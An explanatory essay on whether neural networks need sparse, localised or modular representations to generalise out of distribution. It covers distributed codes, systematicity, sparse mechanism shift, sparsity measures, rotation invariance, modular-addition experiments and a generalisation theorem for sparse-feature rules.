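# Do neural networks need sparse, localised representations to generalise out of distribution?

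## What the claim is and where it came from

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and passes on a simple function of the total. During training, a learning algorithm gradually changes the weights until the network's outputs match a large set of examples. Networks usually do well on new inputs that resemble the examples, but are less reliable on other kinds of input. Some researchers attribute this to how networks represent information, and argue that a network will handle new kinds of input only if its internal representations are sparse (few units active, or few variables mattering at once) and localised (each variable in its own unit or module). An influential argument from the 1980s reached the opposite conclusion.

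### A network meets something unfamiliar

Suppose a company trains a network to name the animal in a photograph, and in the training pictures cows nearly always stand on grass. The *training distribution* is the process that produced those pictures, including which animals appear, against which backgrounds, how often, and through what cameras. A customer then photographs a cow on a beach. That picture comes from a different process, and any such difference is a *distribution shift*. If the network still labels such pictures correctly, it shows *out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation*, which means correct behaviour on inputs from a different distribution than the training data. Networks often fail to do this. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) noted in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that a vision system that normally recognises an object with high accuracy may fail badly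 when the object appears in a setting that was rare in the training set.

The photograph enters the network as pixel values, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The list of activities of a layer's units is that layer's *representation* of the picture. In a localised code, one unit might be active only for grass and another only for horns. In a dense code, also called distributed, grass is a pattern of activity across many units, each of which also takes part in the patterns for horns, sand and many other things. Networks commonly end in a *linear readout*, which computes a weighted sum of the units' activities for each possible label. If the sum for "cow" is highest, the network labels the picture "cow". The sum can draw on many units as easily as on one, so a dense code is not in itself an obstacle to the readout.

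A layer can hold more features than it has units. The activities of 1,000 units are a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a feature can be a direction in that space. Only 1,000 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. Storing features along these overlapping directions is called *superposition*. Overlapping features interfere somewhat when they occur together, so superposition works best when each input contains only a few of the features.

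The animal network could have learned the rule "cow if it has a cow's shape", which fits the training pictures. If every cow stood on grass and no other animal did, "cow if there is grass" would fit them equally well, as would many odder rules. These rules give different answers only on pictures that were not in the training set. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one of them over the others, and every learner needs one. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, based this point on the no-free-lunch theorem, which says roughly that no learning algorithm is best for every problem. They added that the usual guarantees of learning theory assume test inputs come from the training distribution. Drawing any conclusion about a new distribution requires some other assumption that relates it to the old one. The dispute over sparse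 and localised representations is therefore about which bias a network needs.

### The 1986 case for dense codes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, compared two ways for a network to represent things. The straightforward way gives each entity its own unit. The other represents each entity as a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. They said the second way could "generalize automatically to novel situations". In their example, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas like them too.

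Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network with a dense code generalises in this way automatically, because it stores the fact by changing the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee", and many of those units are also active for "gorilla". Suppose the readout is linear and the patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla are lists of ones and zeros, c and g. A simple learning step adds ηc to the readout weights, where η is a small number. This raises the output for gorillas by η(c·g), where c·g is the number of units active in both patterns. If each pattern has ten active units and they share seven, the output for gorillas rises by seven tenths as much as the output for chimpanzees. If each animal has its own single unit, c·g is zero and the output for gorillas doesn't change.

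Later facts can correct a generalisation that went too far. If gibbons and orangutans turn out to dislike onions, the connections from the units common to all apes weaken, and the liking ends up attached to the units specific to chimpanzees. This works only if one part of the pattern is identical across the apes and another part differs.

Hinton and colleagues accepted that one-unit-per-entity codes can generalise if the network has an extra process, such as one that lets activity spread from the chimpanzee unit to the units for similar animals. They conceded that the two kinds of system are then hard to tell apart. They also placed their dense codes inside separate modules, so that the one who likes and the thing liked each have their own group of units, an arrangement they called "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". They warned that sharing units between items helps with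 apes but causes interference when the items are unrelated.

Their argument already involved sparsity in the inputs. They calculated how precisely a set of units can represent a feature, such as the position of an edge, and found that broadly tuned, overlapping units are more precise than narrowly tuned ones. For a feature with six dimensions, doubling the radius of the zone each unit responds to makes the code 32 times as accurate. But this advantage holds only when few such features are present at once, and superposition has a similar limit.

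They also acknowledged the limits of a weighted sum, which can fail even when a representation contains all the information a task requires. Suppose strings consist of w or l, then i or e, then g or r, and only "wig" and "leg" count as words. If each letter has its own unit and one output unit adds up their weighted activities, the scores of "wig" and "leg" have the same total as those of "weg" and "lig", because the two pairs use the same letters. So if both words exceed the threshold, at least one non-word does too. Adding units for the combinations "wi" and "le" solves the problem without requiring a unit for each word.

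In the ape example, the new item resembles old ones. The best-known criticism of these networks concerned a different case, in which familiar items appear in an unfamiliar arrangement.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by networks of simple units, on the grounds that these networks lacked parts they could recombine. A speaker who understands "John loves the girl" always understands "the girl loves John" too, whereas a person who had learned English from a giant phrase book might well know only one of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of speakers systematicity. They thought the one good explanation for it was that both sentences, and both thoughts, consist of the same parts under the same rules.

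They contrasted two machines. The first writes symbols on a tape, and whenever it finds an expression of the form "P and Q" it writes P. The expression contains P, so a single rule covers every case. The second is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The node itself has no parts, so this connection does nothing for "C and D". Spreading each node over many units does not help by itself. Suppose a network represents a belief as a set of active features, such as John-as-lover and Mary-as-loved. If it holds the beliefs that John loves Mary and that Bill hates Sally at the same time, the active features could equally describe John loving Sally and Bill hating Mary. More specific features can be added, but their number soon approaches the number of sentences in the language.

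Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded reusable parts, and processes sensitive to how the parts fit together. They accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, and said that the choice between single units and patterns would usually matter little to their case, so their argument doesn't support localised codes in particular. The same requirement appears in present-day work on *compositional generalisation*, the handling of new combinations of familiar parts.

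Chater and Oaksford replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990) that connectionists had already made many attempts to build structured representations. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), quite a few network models were by then candidate answers to the challenge, but it was generally unclear whether they met it.

### Sparse codes in vision

The idea of making the code itself sparse arose separately, in research on vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained a system to rebuild patches of 16 by 16 pixels, cut from ten photographs of natural scenery, as weighted sums of 192 learned patterns. Training minimised the squared error of the rebuilt patch plus a penalty that rises when many of the weights are active instead of a few. Most of the resulting patterns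 were small oriented strokes, each confined to one part of the patch, much like the stimuli that drive simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals. Principal components analysis, a standard method without the sparsity penalty, gave patterns that covered the whole patch.

This is sparse activation, which Olshausen and Field wanted for efficiency. The outputs of a sparse code are closer to statistically independent, which makes them easier for later stages of processing to use. Their result is good evidence that natural images have sparse structure that a learner can find. It doesn't address OOD generalisation, because they did not test the code on images from another distribution or predict how well it would work on them.

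### From sparse thoughts to sparse changes

The connection to OOD generalisation came in stages. Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, took a cue from theories that treat consciousness as a bottleneck. In his proposal a network keeps a very large representation of its situation, from which an attention mechanism picks out a handful of elements. Those few should be enough for a useful prediction, such as whether a pile of blocks will fall off a table, even where nobody could predict the resting place of each block. The original text of September 2017 is about learning good high-level concepts and does not mention OOD generalisation. In a revision of December 2019 Bengio listed it among the effects that experiments should measure. He also made the underlying assumption exact. The joint probability of the high-level variables V₁, …, Vₙ should have the form

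P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = f₁(S₁) × f₂(S₂) × … / Z

where each factor f looks only at a small subset S of the variables, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is a *sparse factor graph*.

The assumption concerns dependence between variables and does not limit how many units can be active. Bengio asked only that a simple transformation of the large representation pick out each variable, which is possible with a dense code. In the same revision, he wrote that distributed representations improve generalisation.

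Goyal and Bengio then added the assumption that when a distribution shifts, only one or a few high-level variables or mechanisms have changed. They pointed out that people can often explain such a change in a single sentence. They also gave the physical reason that an action happens at a particular place and time, so it can directly affect only a few things, however far the consequences spread. For example, locking some doors in a labyrinth is a small change, but it may greatly change the best route through.

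Schölkopf and colleagues presented the same thought as the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis, and derived it from a more general principle about causes. Suppose that variables z₁, …, zₙ describe some part of the world. Their joint distribution splits into one factor per variable,

p(z₁, …, zₙ) = p(z₁ | causes of z₁) × … × p(zₙ | causes of zₙ)

and each factor is a mechanism. The principle holds that these mechanisms are independent of one another. As *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) spells out, this means both that intervening on one leaves the others as they were and that knowing one gives no information about the others. If so, a small shift will tend to alter a few factors and leave the rest alone. A model with one module per mechanism can then keep most of its modules, and it has little to relearn.

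To illustrate the saving, suppose an infection causes fever in 90% of the people who have it, and 10% of everyone else has a fever for other reasons. An outbreak then raises the share of infected people from 1% to 10%. One model stores the quantities in causal order, with infection first, and another stores the same joint distribution in reverse, with fever first.

| What the model stores | Before the outbreak | After |
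| --- | --- | --- |
| *Causal order* | | |
| Share infected | 1% | 10% |
| Fever, if infected | 90% | 90% |
| Fever, if not infected | 10% | 10% |
| *Reverse order* | | |
| Share with fever | 10.8% | 18% |
| Infected, if fever | 8.3% | 50% |
| Infected, if no fever | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The two models agree perfectly before the outbreak. Afterwards, the first needs one number re-estimated, while the second needs all three re-estimated. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) makes the general point that, with a non-causal factorisation, the whole model needs further training after a shift.

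With enough data from the outbreak, the reverse-order model in this example recovers completely, so the causal model's advantage is that it needs less data to adapt. Schölkopf and colleagues likewise concluded that a learner with the right modules should require fewer examples to adapt. Predictions that use only unchanged mechanisms, such as the chance of fever in an infected person, stay correct without any relearning. But the argument doesn't restrict what happens inside a module, so each one could use a dense code, as in the 1986 scheme.

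The claim also depends on changes in the world being sparse, meaning that each alters only a few causal mechanisms. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, noted that learning under arbitrary changes is impossible, and treated sparse shifts as a hypothesis to explore. Even a sparse change looks sparse only in the right variables. A smudged camera lens alters one mechanism but nearly every pixel, so a network that works from pixels must first discover the variables in which little has changed. A preference for sparsity may also help it find them. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) proves that, under stated conditions, a learner can recover hidden variables by fitting a causal graph with a penalty for having many connections. Those conditions require, among other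 things, that observed actions affect few of the variables, or that each variable depends on few others from the recent past.

It is harder to tell how strongly the proponents mean all this. Goyal and Bengio wrote that splitting knowledge into recombinable pieces makes sense "as a requirement for obtaining systematic generalization", their term for compositional generalisation, and that more data and computing power will not suffice without additional biases. In the same paper, they described inductive biases as "training data in disguise", said that more data can make up for weak ones, and expected the advantage of even good ones to shrink on very large datasets. Saying that a network needs a bias in principle, because no amount of data can replace it, is a much stronger claim than saying that it needs the bias for a given amount of data.

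## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Testing the claim requires deciding what "sparse" refers to, what kind of new input the network will face, and how strictly to interpret "needs". Researchers differ on all three, and evidence against one version of the claim often doesn't rule out the others.

### Five properties that share a name

Researchers use "sparse" or "localised" for at least five properties of a network:

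- *Sparse activation*: only a small share of a layer's units is active for any one input.
- *Localised code*: each variable has its own unit or small group of units.
- *Sparse dependence*: an output depends on only a few of the available inputs or features.
- *Locality*: an output depends only on nearby pixels or words, which is a special case of sparse dependence.
- *Modular or sparse connections*: most of the possible connections between units are missing. In a modular network, the remaining connections form parts that each handle one operation and interact little.

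Suppose a layer has three units that describe a square in a picture. One holds the square's horizontal position, another its height above the ground and the third its size, each as a number between 1 and 2. This code is perfectly localised, but its activation is not sparse, because all three units are active for every picture. The ape code of 1986 can be sparse without being localised. If each animal activates ten units out of 100, and each unit serves many animals, then no unit stands for chimpanzees alone.

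Sparse dependence is a property of the rule a network computes. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the input features. A network that checks whether a string of 100 letters begins and ends with the same letter computes a 2-sparse rule. The rule isn't local, because the two letters are at opposite ends of the string, and the network may represent both in a dense code. Sparse connectivity is also a separate property, because each unit could receive input from only two units in the layer below while every unit is active all the time.

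Even sparse activation has two meanings in neuroscience. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* distinguishes population sparseness (how many units respond to one stimulus) from lifetime sparseness (how many stimuli one unit responds to). If the same ten units out of 100 fire for every input, the layer has high population sparseness, but it is effectively a dense layer of ten units. According to *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, differing definitions have led to controversy over which codes count as sparse.

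### Measuring sparsity and localisation

Activities in a trained network are rarely exactly zero, so counting the active units doesn't work well. The usual measures ask how unevenly activity is distributed. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, give formulas for several of them. Let h be the list of activities of a layer's d units, L1 the sum of their absolute values, and L2 the square root of the sum of their squares. Then

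Hoyer sparsity = (√d − L1/L2) / (√d − 1)

This is 1 if only one unit is active and 0 if all units are equally active. *Top-k energy* is the share of the total energy, Σhᵢ², that comes from the k% of units with the largest activities. *Effective rank* is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)/d, where pᵢ = hᵢ²/Σhⱼ² is each unit's share of the energy. It increases as activity spreads across units, from 1/d for a single active unit to 1 for a uniform layer. For four units, the measures have the following values.

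| Activities | Hoyer sparsity | Top-25% energy | Effective rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The name "effective rank" can mislead because it refers to two different measures. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) uses it for the spread of a matrix's singular values, which stay the same under rotation. The measure in the table depends entirely on the choice of axes.

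Hoyer sparsity also depends on the width of the layer. Two copies of (1, 0, 0, 0) placed end to end have the same fraction of active units as one copy, but their Hoyer sparsity is 0.77 instead of 1. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0.75 in both cases. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tested common measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all. Hoyer sparsity failed only the criterion that duplicating the values should not change the score. It is therefore suitable for comparing layers of equal width but can mislead when widths differ.

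None of these measures can detect a localised code, because they take no account of what the units stand for. That requires a disentanglement score. A widely used one is DCI, by Eastwood and Williams, which *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) and *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) both describe. The experimenter trains a predictor of each known factor from the units, and records how important unit i is for predicting factor j. Dividing by the unit's total importance gives shares pᵢⱼ. With K factors, the unit's score is

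Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_K pᵢⱼ

A unit's disentanglement score is 1 if the unit helps predict only one factor and 0 if it helps predict all of them equally. The layer's score is the average over its units, weighted by their importance. Two other scores measure whether predicting each factor relies on a single unit (completeness) and how accurately the predictors recover the factors (informativeness).

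The three units that describe a square have a disentanglement of 1, but their Hoyer sparsity is only 0.08 for a picture with activities (1, 1.5, 2). An experimenter who measured only Hoyer sparsity would conclude that this localised code was about as dense as possible. DCI has a weakness too, because someone must already know the factors and choose a predictor.

### Rotating a sparse code

Four items have the codes in the middle column below. A rotation of the four-dimensional space turns them into the codes on the right.

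| Item | Original code | Rotated code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (½, −½, ½, −½) |
| C | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −½, −½) |
| D | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (½, −½, −½, ½) |

Every item's Hoyer sparsity drops from 1 to 0. If we treat each item as a factor and measure importance by the size of the readout weights, disentanglement also drops from 1 to 0. But the distance between any two items does not change, nor does the distance between any two mixtures of items.

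Now fit a linear readout by ridge regression, which chooses weights w to minimise

Σ (y − w·x)² + λ‖w‖²

where x is a code, y the correct output, ‖w‖² the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Write Q for the rotation. Whatever weights w do on the original codes, the weights Qw do on the rotated ones, because (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x. The penalty is the same too, because ‖Qw‖ = ‖w‖. Ridge regression therefore makes identical predictions from the two codes for every input, however unlike the training data it is.

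For example, if λ = 1 and the only training item is A, with correct output 1, the best weights on the original codes are (½, 0, 0, 0). A new input that combines A and B has the code (1, 1, 0, 0), so the prediction is ½. On the rotated codes the best weights are (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), the new input is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the prediction is again ½. The lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead of their squares, also predicts ½ from the original codes when λ = 1. But from the rotated codes it sets every weight to zero and predicts 0, because the same readout now needs four weights and incurs twice the penalty.

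The sparsity of individual units can matter only if the learner, or a later layer, depends on the choice of axes, as the lasso does but ridge regression does not.

Sparse dependence can be defined in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Aaronson and colleagues point out that a change of axes can make a rule that depends on one coordinate depend on many. They therefore also study *subspace juntas*, rules that depend only on the input's position within a low-dimensional subspace. Such a rule still depends on few quantities, even if each one combines many coordinates. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical argument that training a network to classify recovers the underlying features only up to a linear transformation, so a further step of sparse coding is needed to find the individual features. A layer can therefore encode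 a sparse set of features while nearly all of its units are active.

### Which parts of a network notice the axes

The same trick works on large language models. These are transformers, which pass a hidden state x through a stack of blocks. Each block computes an update and adds it to the hidden state. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short derivation for an update of the form

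F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

where W_in and W_out are matrices of weights and σ is a nonlinear operation on the block's internal units. Replace x by Qx, W_in by W_in Qᵀ, and W_out by Q W_out. Since QᵀQ is the identity, the internal units receive W_in QᵀQx = W_in x, exactly as before, and the block adds QF(x), which is the old update in the new axes. With the same change in every block, the whole model computes the same function from a rotated hidden state. LayerNorm, a common rescaling step, gets in the way because it subtracts the average over all coordinates, and so singles out one direction. RMSNorm, which many newer models use, only divides by the length of the hidden state, and rotation doesn't change that.

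*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applied rotations to the LLaMA-2 models, in which a few coordinates have far larger values than the rest. Rotation spreads those values out without changing the model's output. The purpose was to round all the numbers to four bits. Rounding does depend on the choice of axes, because a few huge coordinates make the rounding of the others less accurate. After rotation and rounding, the largest model kept 99% of its accuracy on tasks for which it was given no examples.

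The rotated model (before rounding) correctly handles every kind of new input that the original model does. So in a model of this type, generalisation can't require the hidden state to be concentrated on a few coordinates. But the argument doesn't extend to a nonlinear σ. Functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, act on each unit separately, so rotating the inputs to those units would change what the network computes.

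The training method may also depend on the choice of axes. Plain gradient descent does not, and neither do the newer methods Muon and Shampoo, as Singh shows for models that multiply two weight matrices together. Adam, the standard choice for language models, does depend on the axes, as do RMSProp and Lion. Adam divides the step for each weight by an estimate of how large that weight's gradients are. If the gradient is (4, 3), Adam's first step is about equally long in both coordinates. If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), the step goes entirely along the first axis, which is a different direction. Singh trained copies of a transformer whose attention weights differed only by a rotation that left their outputs identical. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the relevant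 products of weights differed by 56%.

Depending on the axes is not always an advantage for a training method. Singh also tested nine methods on recovering a hidden low-rank matrix from too few measurements to determine it. With a well-chosen learning rate, each of the four methods that do not depend on the axes got its relative error below 0.3, but none of the five that do depend on them got below 0.3 at any rate tried. Low rank is a kind of simplicity that does not depend on the axes. When the simplicity does lie along the axes, learners that do not depend on them are at a disadvantage, as *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) proves for sparse linear rules.

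In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) gave 627 sentences to 12 trained language models and matched each unit in one model to the most similar unit in another. The average correlation was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop is small, but it occurred for every pair of models tested. The models' axes therefore carry some meaning of their own, though most of the agreement between models remains after the rotation.

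### Modular addition: few frequencies, many neurons

Whether a network's representation is sparse can depend on what one counts, as a small arithmetic task shows. In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers a and b below some prime P and must give the remainder when a + b is divided by P, as a clock does with hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for P = 113. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on the rest, and they then worked out how it computed the answers.

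The network places each number on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113 for some frequency k. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. For each possible answer c, the network computes

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is largest when c is correct. At a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well. Summing over several frequencies makes the waves reinforce each other only at the right answer. This network used five of the 56 possible frequencies. Removing any of the five from its output did clear damage, and removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

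The solution is therefore sparse in terms of frequencies but not in terms of neurons. Of the 512 neurons in the main layer, 433 respond mostly to a single frequency, and 44 of those share frequency 14. A fairly small group of neurons carries the position on the circle for frequency 14, so one might call the code for that variable localised, but nearly the whole layer carries the sum a + b.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same pattern of one frequency per neuron in a simpler network with P = 23. Each neuron gives a noisy signal, and the neurons that share a frequency cancel one another's errors in something like a majority vote. But their network used all 11 available frequencies, so even whether a network uses only a few frequencies depends on the setting. One frequency per neuron isn't inevitable either, since *A Counterexample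 to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with just one neuron can end up with a mixture of frequencies.

The best evidence that the spread over neurons is optional comes from an experiment that changed it on purpose. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 neurons per layer on addition with P = 31. They measured the spread as an effective number of neurons, (Σaⱼ)²/Σaⱼ², where aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. This number was about 154 after ordinary training with Adam, and 254 when they rescaled the training signal to be equally strong for every neuron. Both kinds of network used the same method of adding angles. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 99.8% for the concentrated networks and 97.6% for the spread-out ones. With 2,048 neurons per layer, the effective numbers were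 332 and 2,046, and both kinds reached 99.8%.

So a concentrated circuit in a trained network may reflect how it was trained more than what the task requires. But these experiments test only in-distribution generalisation, because the held-out pairs are a random sample from the same grid as the training pairs. An argument about out-of-distribution generalisation needs test data from a different distribution than the training data.

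### Four kinds of shift

Imagine a network that reads shop receipts and adds up the prices. Its training receipts are on white paper and have at most ten lines, and no item costs more than £20. At least four things could change.

In one kind of distribution shift, a feature irrelevant to the answer changes. For example, a network trained to read totals from white receipts may be given a pink one. It will fail if it has learned a rule such as "the total, but halved on pink paper", which fits white receipts perfectly. Aaronson and colleagues give a minimal example. If x₂ is 0 throughout training, the rules "x₁" and "x₁ XOR x₂" agree on every training example but give opposite answers when x₂ is 1. A preference for rules with fewer inputs selects x₁, so sparse dependence is directly relevant to this shift.

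*New combinations.* A test receipt lists both milk and batteries, which were common in training but never appeared together. Handling it requires compositional generalisation, as in Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Modules and localised codes are most naturally suited to this shift, because a part that processes milk the same way whatever else is on the receipt needs no further training.

*Greater length or number* means that a test input has more elements than any in training. Suppose a network learns to add up receipts of at most ten lines and is then tested on one with thirty. If it has separate weights for each line, the weights for lines 11 to 30 have never been trained, but a network that applies the same operation to each line in turn can continue past line 10. Reusing weights helps here, possibly together with locality. Sparse activation alone does not help with the extra lines. A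 longer receipt also tends to have a larger total than any in training, so an experimenter who wants to study length alone can fill the long receipts with cheap items.

A test can also use values outside the trained range. Suppose a network trained on prices up to £20 must work out the sales tax on an item that costs £500. The tax depends only on the price, so the dependence is about as sparse as it can be, and a single unit may represent the price. Yet the training data fit a flat rate just as well as a rate that doubles above £20. Sparsity determines which variables matter, but some other bias must determine how the function continues where there are no data.

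Studies don't always distinguish these shifts. Jin and colleagues, for example, treat harder maths problems, extra answer choices, texts that contradict what a model has learned, and longer texts as forms of increasing difficulty. Only the extra choices (greater number) and longer texts (greater length) clearly match one of the four shifts. A result for one shift gives little reason to expect the same result for another.

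### What "needs" can mean

For a given property and a given shift, there are still several claims one could make, and different evidence would refute each.

| Claim | Meaning | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needed in principle | No system without the property can generalise in the stated way | One system that lacks the property and generalises |
| Needed at a given budget | A stated learner fails to find such a system with the data and compute allowed | The same learner finding one within that budget |
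| Sufficient | Every system with the property generalises in the stated way | One system that has the property and fails |
| Merely helpful | The property makes generalisation cheaper or more likely, but systems without it can manage | A fair comparison that finds no worthwhile gain, or proof that the property is needed |

A counterexample can refute the claim that a property is needed in principle whether it is built by hand, trained on impractically large amounts of data, or made by rotating a finished network. But it must lack that property. A rotated language model has a less concentrated hidden state, but it computes the same function as the original, so its outputs depend on exactly the same inputs. It therefore can't refute the claim that sparse dependence is needed.

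A rotated network also doesn't refute "needed at a given budget", because the learner found the concentrated version first and might never have found the rotated one by itself. One dense network that fails is weak support for this claim, since a different learning rate might have made it succeed. The claim has little content unless it specifies the learner, the amount of data and the compute. "Sufficient" is the easiest of the four claims to refute, and the sales-tax example already refutes it for values outside the trained range. Serious versions of it therefore restrict the kind of shift.

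In Sager and colleagues' experiment, whether concentrated representations look necessary depends on how much further training is allowed. After training on addition, the networks trained on subtraction. The concentrated ones took 640 passes through the data, on average, to reach 90% accuracy. The spread-out ones took 1,540, about as long as new networks starting from scratch (1,410). Concentration would therefore look necessary with a limit of 1,000 passes, but merely helpful with a limit of 2,000. It hardly helped on multiplication, where both kinds took longer than new networks. Because these networks trained on the new task, the experiment is evidence about whether the right structure speeds up adaptation, not whether it produces correct behaviour without retraining.

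Even someone who claims only that sparsity is helpful may be crediting the wrong property. A concentrated network has many neurons that it barely uses, and it can use them for a new task. When Sager and colleagues removed those neurons before the switch to subtraction, the concentrated networks needed 1,204 passes instead of 652. About two thirds of their advantage had come from spare capacity. Researchers comparing sparse and dense networks need to control for side effects like this before they attribute a difference in generalisation to sparsity.

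## When depending on few features guarantees generalisation

The claim comes closest to a general guarantee about new distributions when "sparse" means depending on few input features. Aaronson and colleagues prove that a learned rule that uses few input features will keep working on new data if the new data resemble the training data in the features that matter. The theorem does not limit how many hidden units are active.

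To make their XOR example concrete, suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using training photographs that all happen to have a red top-left pixel. Let x₁ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let x₂ be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The correct rule is x₁, and the competing rule "x₁ XOR x₂" outputs 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1.

| Photograph | x₁ | x₂ | Correct answer | x₁ XOR x₂ |
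| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat, red pixel (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog, red pixel (training) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat, yellow pixel (new) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog, yellow pixel (new) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The XOR rule is wrong on every photograph with a yellow pixel. Training on more photographs with red pixels won't reveal this error, but a preference for rules that depend on fewer features excludes the XOR rule.

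Aaronson and colleagues relate this to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has seen fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green". The grue rule depends on the date as well as the kind of stone, so it is less sparse. Goodman replied that people who grew up with "grue" as a basic word would need the date to define "green". Counting features therefore makes sense only with a fixed list of features, which the theorem assumes.

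### The theorem and its proof

Let f be the correct rule and h the learned one, and suppose that each uses at most k of the n input features. Let A be the set of features that f or h uses, which has at most 2k members. The learner receives m training examples, where

m ≥ C · (V + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed k-sparse rule h that fits all the training examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of test inputs. This holds for any test distribution in which the features in A have the same joint distribution as in training, however the other features change.

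C is a constant. V is the *VC dimension* of the allowed rules on k features, meaning the largest number of points that these rules can label in every possible way. For linear rules it is k + 1. The term k log n accounts for not knowing in advance which k features matter, since there are at most nᵏ ways to choose them.

The proof has three steps:

1. Combining the rules for every choice of k features gives a class whose VC dimension is at most 4V + 10k ln n. A classical theorem from the 1980s then shows that m examples are enough for an error of at most ε on the training distribution.
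2. Neither f nor h uses any feature outside A, so the features in A alone determine whether the two rules disagree on an input.
3. Those features have the same joint distribution in the test data, so f and h disagree equally often there.

The condition has to cover the features of the learned rule as well as those of the correct one. If k = 1, the XOR rule is not allowed, and x₁ is the only rule that fits. If k = 2, the XOR rule is allowed and fits perfectly, but A now contains x₂, so the theorem guarantees the XOR rule's accuracy only on photographs with a red pixel, not on those with a yellow pixel.

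A rule must also ignore irrelevant features if it is to generalise under every possible change in them. Suppose the correct function f ignores x₂, but for some values of the relevant features the learned rule h gives different answers as x₂ changes. At least one of those answers must be wrong, and a test distribution can always contain the values of x₂ that produce wrong answers while leaving the distribution of the relevant features unchanged. So h must ignore x₂ for nearly all values of the relevant features that occur. In principle, then, h must use nothing that f ignores, but it need not use few features. If the correct answer depends on 500 features, a rule that uses only ten of them is not guaranteed to generalise.

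### Shifts that the theorem leaves out

The theorem fits the first of the four shifts in the receipt example, a change in an irrelevant feature, but its guarantee can fail even there. In the earlier cow example, the shape rule and the grass rule each use one feature, so the learner can't choose between them by counting features. If it picks grass, A contains both grass and shape. Their joint distribution changes on the beach, so the guarantee no longer holds.

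A more general version of the theorem lets the distribution of the relevant features differ somewhat between training and test. It requires a number r such that any event involving the features in A that has probability p ≥ ε in the test data has probability at least r·p in training. If one breed of dog makes up 50% of the test photographs but only 5% of the training photographs, r is at most 0.1, and the bound on the number of examples increases slightly more than tenfold. But if at least a fraction ε of the test data has a price, a length or a combination of relevant features that never occurred in training, r is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

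Sparse dependence can help with new combinations in another way. In *Learning by Analogy*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) model images as arising from a hierarchy of hidden variables, each of which depends directly on a few others, its parents. Suppose no training image shows a peacock eating rice. They prove that a model can handle this scene if, for every hidden variable, the values its parents take in the new scene also occurred together in some training scene. The training scene can be different for each variable, so an image of a chicken eating rice can show how a beak meets rice, while an image of a peacock by itself shows the tail.

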